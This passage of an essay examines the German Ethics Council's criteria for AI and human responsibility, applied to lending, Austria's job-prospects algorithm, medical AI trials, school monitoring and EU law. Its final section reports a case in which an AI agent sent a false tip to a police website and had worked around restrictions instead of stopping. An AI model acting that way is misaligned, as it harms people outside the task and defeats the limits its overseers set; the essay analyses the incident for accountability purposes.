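Another limit protects moral competence. The Council thinks AI crosses it when improving performance turns, perhaps unnoticed, into replacing people's moral judgement and the responsibility that goes with it. The program may predict that the baker will fall behind with his payments, but whether he should get three more months is also a moral question, and using a cut-off score decides it in advance for everybody. The Council adds that even if 99 out of 100 people with a certain profile reoffend or leave school without a qualification, nobody knows whether the person in question is the exception. A loan officer doesn't know this either, so the better argument for involving her is that she can hear about the roadworks and the baker can ask her for reasons.

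The two versions of the Opinion differ on the last limit, which concerns the person at the end of the process. The English summary requires "a person equipped with the power of decision" who takes responsibility for "that decision". Read strictly, this would rule out automatic approval of even a small online loan. The German text requires only that people with the power to decide remain visible at the end of the technical procedures. An officer who can reopen any case might meet that requirement. However, the same recommendation says that AI should support decisions and not replace them, so the stricter reading is probably closer to what the Council wanted.

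### When one person's gain is another's loss

Suppose the bank has completed all seven steps and broken no limit. Most applicants now get faster answers, some get loans they would never have had, a few reliable people no longer get one, and the officers have become less skilled. The Council offers no common measure for weighing these gains and losses. It treats options, skills, authorship and room to flourish as if they increased and decreased together, but an officer may have better information and more time while making fewer decisions that are really hers.

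Even a single kind of loss can be hard to distribute fairly. Suppose two districts have 100 applicants each, and 20 would fail to repay in the first and 40 in the second. The program advises against 20 people in the first district and 40 in the second, and the officers always follow it. In both districts, it catches three quarters of those who would fail to repay, and three quarters of the people it rejects would have failed. But it wrongly rejects 5 of the 80 reliable applicants in the first district, about 6%, and 10 of the 60 in the second, about 17%. As long as the program wrongly rejects anyone, the bank can equalise these two error rates only by giving up one of the other equalities.

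The Council knows that fairness goals can conflict in this way. It concludes that developers should not choose between them and calls for democratic procedures instead. The choice may have to be reopened repeatedly.

More generally, the Council replies that judgement must depend on context. It wants people to consider the perspectives of everyone involved and the long-term effects in each case, and to give special protection to vulnerable and disadvantaged groups. This is reasonable, since a delay that annoys one applicant may bankrupt another, and no general formula would capture that difference. But the Council gives both a strong and a weak version of this protection. At one point it says that some people's options must not grow at the expense of others', especially the disadvantaged. If this applied to everyone, it would forbid nearly every innovation, including those whose side effects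 the Council calls normal. Elsewhere it says only that such differences must be taken into account, which hardly forbids anything.

A workable rule between the two would give more weight to losses for people who are already badly off, and would require those who gain to justify these losses to those who lose. Under this rule, the bank would look first at the reliable applicants in the second district, but it still would not know how many faster answers could make up for one wrongful refusal.

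The weighing is even harder when losses are gradual. The Council admits that such losses are difficult to prove and that people may notice them too late to reverse them. Warning early risks sounding hostile to technology, but people who wait for proof risk playing the danger down. The bank can reduce this problem by measuring its officers' skills before the launch and deciding in advance how large a decline would make it change course. It has to measure them before the launch because, once every officer has learned the job with the program, there will be nobody left to compare them with.

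### The person at the end in EU law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is less strict than the Council about who must decide. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include most programs that assess the creditworthiness of individuals, but it does not require a person to make every decision. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Those who use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which is more specific than the Council's recommendation. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for systems like the bank's. A bank planning for these duties therefore needs to check which date is in force.

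The EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018, comes closer to the Council's position. It generally gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person can then demand that a human intervene. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The court considered how the decision was actually made as well as who formally made it, as the Council had done nine months earlier.

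In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Eva Buddeberg (2026) sets demanding conditions for effective human oversight. The overseer must understand the proposed decision, know enough about how the system works, be able to give due weight to the moral and legal aspects of each case, and have enough time. A loan officer who handles 200 applications in an eight-hour day, for example, has less than two and a half minutes for each.

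Buddeberg welcomes human oversight but doubts that suitable people are always available. She argues that if nobody understands how a system reached its result, the overseer cannot justify that result and can at best explain why people used the system. This is a serious problem for the Council's last limit. When a program is opaque, the officer at the end of the process may be the wrong person to ask for reasons. The managers can at least explain why they chose it, so they should answer for more than the table above suggests.

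Buddeberg also offers an answer to who sets the norms. She draws on the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that all members of a community that argues and gives reasons share responsibility for finding problems, discussing them and making sure someone takes on the resulting tasks. From the American political theorist Iris Marion Young she takes the idea that people who take part in processes that produce injustice share responsibility for changing them, even if no court could hold them liable. Young thought liability alone lets people off too easily, because they can plead ignorance, point to their employer or say they were powerless.

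Buddeberg, following Apel, argues that shared responsibility is the basis for individual duties and does not replace them. This responds to the worry that if everyone is responsible, nobody is, which is the diffusion of responsibility the Council wants to prevent. At the savings bank, sharing responsibility could mean that applicants and staff help to review the cut-off score every year. Someone at the bank would still have to call the review meeting and answer for what the bank did with its conclusions.

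## The test applied to welfare, medicine, schools and AI agents

### Welfare: the Austrian job-prospects model

One of the Council's main examples of lost authorship is a program for sorting unemployed people. Austria's public employment service began developing it in 2016 and planned to make its advisers use it from January 2021. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2023), the country's supreme administrative court, lists ten kinds of data the program used, including age, sex, education, health impairments and care duties. The program estimated a jobseeker's chance of finding work from these data and put her in a group with high, medium or low prospects. It took no account of motivation, debts, addiction or housing.

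Jürgen Holl, Günter Kernbeiß and Michael Wagner-Pinter, who built the model, published its cut-offs and one of its equations in 2018. A jobseeker had high prospects if her chance of at least 90 days' unsubsidised work in the next seven months was above 66%. She had low prospects if her chance of at least 180 days' work in the next two years was below 25%. Everyone else was in the middle group. The published equation adds up points and converts the total *x* into an estimate of the shorter-term chance, 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>).

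Take a 38-year-old Austrian woman who looks after a child, has worked fairly steadily in shops and lives where jobs are easy to find. Her score would be:

| Characteristic | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.10 |
| Woman | −0.14 |
| Aged 30 to 49 | −0.13 |
| Completed apprenticeship | +0.28 |
| Care duties | −0.15 |
| Registered as unemployed in one of the previous four years | +0.65 |
| Total | +0.61 |

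This gives her a 65% chance and puts her in the middle group. A man with the same history would score 0.90, because the model deducted points for care duties only from women. His chance would be 71%, so he would be in the top group.

The lower score could help her because, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the service wanted to give the most support to the middle group. But if she were 50 and had a health impairment, her short-term chance would be 35% and she might fall into the bottom group, depending on a separate equation for the longer period. PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22* reports that people in that group could still get 90 to 95% of the support measures, but not the expensive specialised training. The main losers were therefore people whose poor prospects that training could have improved.

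The Deutscher Ethikrat, following a study from the Austrian Academy of Sciences, says the program served a restrictive fiscal policy, whereas a welfare system should start from what each person needs. It adds that jobseekers must help work out what support they need, because otherwise even generous support may soon lose its effect. The second point is about authorship and seems right. The first is an objection to the service's priorities, because an adviser without a computer would turn away many of the same people if told to save expensive courses for those most likely to benefit.

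The service's managers had to answer for those priorities and the cut-offs, and its advisers for each classification, but it was less clear to whom they had to answer. Austria's data protection authority banned the program in August 2020, effective January 2021, mainly because no law specifically authorised this kind of profiling. The authority conceded that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but objected that the guidelines did not bind the service and that nobody outside the service could review whether advisers followed them.

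The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban in December 2020. Three years later, two weeks after the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Schufa's credit scores, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof) annulled the lower court's decision and sent the case back. On 1 September 2025 the lower court again found for the employment service. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority could still bring an extraordinary appeal.

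The service had already deleted the program and its data in autumn 2020, losing work worth about 2.5 million euros. Its head, Johannes Kopf, told VOL.AT and other media that he would not revive the program. The Council had nevertheless described it in the present tense in March 2023.

The court's 2025 reasoning is close to the Council's concerns. Advisers had to interview each person first, could correct the result, and had training in spotting what the program missed. The program could not overwrite their corrections, and managers could see if an adviser never made any. The court therefore called the advisers' role "not merely formal, but rather substantive". The ruling is good evidence about the rules, but compulsory use never began, so nobody knows how advisers would have behaved after five years of short appointments. The authority had worried that advisers would routinely adopt the program's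 result.

### Giving reasons for following the program

According to the Deutscher Ethikrat, the Austrian system also required advisers to record and justify any decision to move someone to a different group. The Council thinks such rules strengthen automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. In its discussion of child protection and probation, it sets out the opposite rule, under which officials must give reasons for following the program. They could point to their own assessment or to a discussion with colleagues.

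Under the Austrian rule, the adviser would have to write a note to move the 38-year-old into the top group. The Council's rule would instead require a note to leave the woman in the group the program chose, explaining why the adviser herself considers her prospects middling. In its recommendations, the German Ethics Council says only that this idea "must be examined". The obvious alternative, a warning notice, has even less support. American courts and probation officers get one with COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and the Council found no evidence on whether the notice works.

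The main problem with the Council's rule is the number of notes it requires. If advisers agree with the program in 95 of 100 cases, they would write 95 notes under the Council's rule and five under the Austrian one. Writing so many encourages stock sentences, and some advisers might reject a sensible recommendation just to avoid writing a note. It would be better to have advisers enter their own classification before they see the program's, and to ask for reasons only if the two differ, whichever one they then choose. They would write far fewer notes, in exactly the cases where the program might have changed their minds.

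### Medicine: what if the AI does better alone?

Two of the German Ethics Council's medical recommendations can conflict. The Council wants all relevant patients to have an AI application if careful studies show that it is superior to conventional treatment. It also says that fully replacing doctors would endanger patients, and that even severe staff shortages could not justify doing so.

Swedish researchers have shown how to satisfy both in breast cancer screening. Their MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI, in which a program first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a 10. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the standard group, with 44% fewer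 readings in the AI group. They also recalled slightly more healthy women for tests in the AI group, about 1.5% compared with 1.4%.

Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. Jessie Gommers and colleagues therefore also counted the cancers that appeared between screenings. They reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026 that there were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The trial showed that AI was not worse by this measure, as it was designed to do, but it was not designed to test whether fewer women die.

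Women whose dangerous cancers are found earlier gain most. Women who get treatment they did not need are worse off, and radiologists may be too, because they read far fewer images and so get less practice. Radiologists are still responsible for each result, but for most mammograms that responsibility now falls on one radiologist instead of two.

A study from Poland suggests that losing practice can affect doctors' performance. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4%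 of patients before and 22.4% after.

If the doctors really lost skill, this harmed the patients they examined without the program. But the study was not a randomised trial, and the patients may have differed between the two periods. One reason to suspect this is that even doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a lower rate than without AI in the first period. The study gives clinics a good reason to measure doctors' skills before introducing such a program, but it is weak evidence of how fast skills decline.

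Doctors can also make worse decisions while they are using AI. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on average, and the others 85%. All 44 had received 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. This makes the Austrian court's trust in training look optimistic, although doctors in an experiment may take less care than advisers who have to face the person they are deciding about.

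Mammography is an easy case for the Council because the doctor and the program did better together. In diagnosis from written cases, the doctor sometimes adds little. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues found that doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, Selin Everett and colleagues tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who used it as a second opinion 82%, and those with only conventional resources 75%. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the two groups that worked with it could have been due to chance.

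These were written cases with the relevant facts already collected, and the models are now old. But suppose a trial with real patients showed the same gap, and out of 1,000 patients the AI alone diagnosed 900 correctly and doctors with AI 850. Keeping the doctor in charge of the diagnosis would then mean that 50 fewer patients were diagnosed correctly.

In that case, I think the Council's criteria favour letting the AI make the diagnosis. The Council rules out replacing doctors, but diagnosis is only part of their work. A doctor would still examine the patient, find out what matters to him, explain the options and take responsibility for the treatment. The Council also cares most about the people affected by a decision, and a correct diagnosis gives a patient more real options than a more autonomous doctor who gets it wrong. The hospital that chose the program would have to be responsible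 for the diagnoses, because a doctor can't be responsible for diagnoses he isn't allowed to change.

The Council's general recommendation that AI should support human decisions and not replace them poses a difficulty. Read strictly, it would let the doctor overrule the program whenever she liked, and the extra errors would come back. A reasonable compromise would be to let her overrule it if she has information the program lacked, such as a symptom the patient mentioned only on his way out, and otherwise to have her ask a colleague before overruling it. The Council's claim that replacing doctors endangers patients would also need revising, since it is a prediction that trials can refute. Its other reason for not replacing doctors, that patients in complex situations need a person to deal with, does not depend on whether the doctor or the program diagnoses more accurately.

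The test is harder to apply to psychotherapy. The Council notes that apps have in some cases already replaced therapists almost completely, often with few checks on quality or privacy. They also reach people who would otherwise get help too late or not at all. For someone who has no therapist, an app isn't a replacement, and forbidding it would only take away an option. The risk is that health insurers will pay for fewer therapists because apps are available, in which case an app that expands one patient's authorship now could diminish another's in ten years.

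### Schools: the split over monitoring attention

Some developers want to use cameras or headsets to measure whether pupils are paying attention. A teacher with 28 pupils might then notice the quiet girl at the back who has been lost since the lesson began. But the system would monitor pupils all day, and head teachers could use the same data to judge teachers. A boy staring out of the window may be thinking about the problem on the board, while his neighbour has learned to look at the teacher and think about football. If pupils know the system scores their faces, more of them will learn to look attentive when they aren't.

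The Council's members agreed that the technology available in 2023 was not good enough to justify analysing attention and emotions in this way, but they disagreed about future use. Some would allow it if researchers showed that it improved learning and if the monitoring had no unacceptable effects on privacy and autonomy. Others thought the effects on privacy, autonomy and justice were unacceptable in general and wanted a ban in schools. In the chapter itself, the Council takes the second position, saying that such invasive data collection must be rejected because it is incompatible with its concept of education, which aims at free people capable of judgement.

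Both groups used the same idea of authorship and largely agreed on what pupils would lose. Better studies could settle whether monitoring improves learning, but they would not end the dispute, because the second group would want a ban even if it did. The members disagree about whether a gain in learning could ever make up for being watched, and the test does not resolve this. The test still narrowed the dispute considerably, because all the members could reject the existing products without settling that question.

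EU law has since settled much of the Council's question about schools. Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces from biometric data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. A camera that only records where pupils are looking may not be banned, so schools could still face the question with some products. The teacher would be a poor choice to hold responsible for these products, because the school authority buys them and pupils cannot refuse them.

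The Council returned to young people in June 2026, after Julia Klöckner, the president of the Bundestag, suggested the subject. According to the Council's press release, *Kein pauschales Social-Media-Verbot für Kinder und Jugendliche*, the Opinion contains 13 recommendations and rejects a statutory minimum age for social media in favour of protection based on risk. The Opinion's title refers to protection, participation and empowerment rather than authorship, but the last two cover similar ground. A minimum age would take social media away from every child below it, including those who use it sensibly, and children need some practice at deciding for themselves if they are to become authors of their lives.

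### AI agents: a false tip to the police

In the cases so far, people had at least chosen which task to hand over. This is not always true with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in many steps on their own. In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked it as spam. Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other cases in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. Fortune reported on the tip the same month.

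The Council's five questions about responsibility have plausible answers here:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Anthropic, and the staff who ran the model with access to live websites |
| For what? | Letting it act on real sites, and taking two months to detect and report the tip |
| To whom? | The police, and people who depend on their work, such as the relatives of murder victims |
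| Before whom? | The courts, the public and perhaps a regulator |
| Under which norm? | The duty to take reasonable care not to harm others |

The test becomes difficult to apply at the second question. Nobody at Anthropic asked for a tip, so no person can give reasons for a decision to send one. Pennsylvania's law on false reports to the police does not help much either, because it applies to people who knowingly give false information, and no person intended to send this tip, whether or not an agent can have intentions of its own.

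This leaves negligence, which for the Council depends on whether someone could have foreseen and avoided the harm. Anthropic found that in most of its cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, so the staff had taken precautions, but they had also seen some risk. Few people would have predicted a tip about a murder, but it was not hard to predict more generally that a model with access to real websites would sooner or later do something unwanted on one of them. That has been even easier to predict since October 2026, so a company that repeats the mistake will have less of an excuse.

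It is also unclear to whom Anthropic is accountable. The company investigated itself and decided what to publish. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable", but they had filed the message as spam and had little chance of discovering that an AI company's model sent it. Anthropic sensibly suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, but it did so voluntarily, and the people affected had no say in the decision.

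Anthropic called the impact of these incidents minimal, which is fair for a single tip in a spam folder. The larger risk is to the tip line itself, which is useful because a frightened witness can write to the police without giving a name. If agents sent many false tips, the police might have to ask everyone for identification, and some witnesses would then stay silent.
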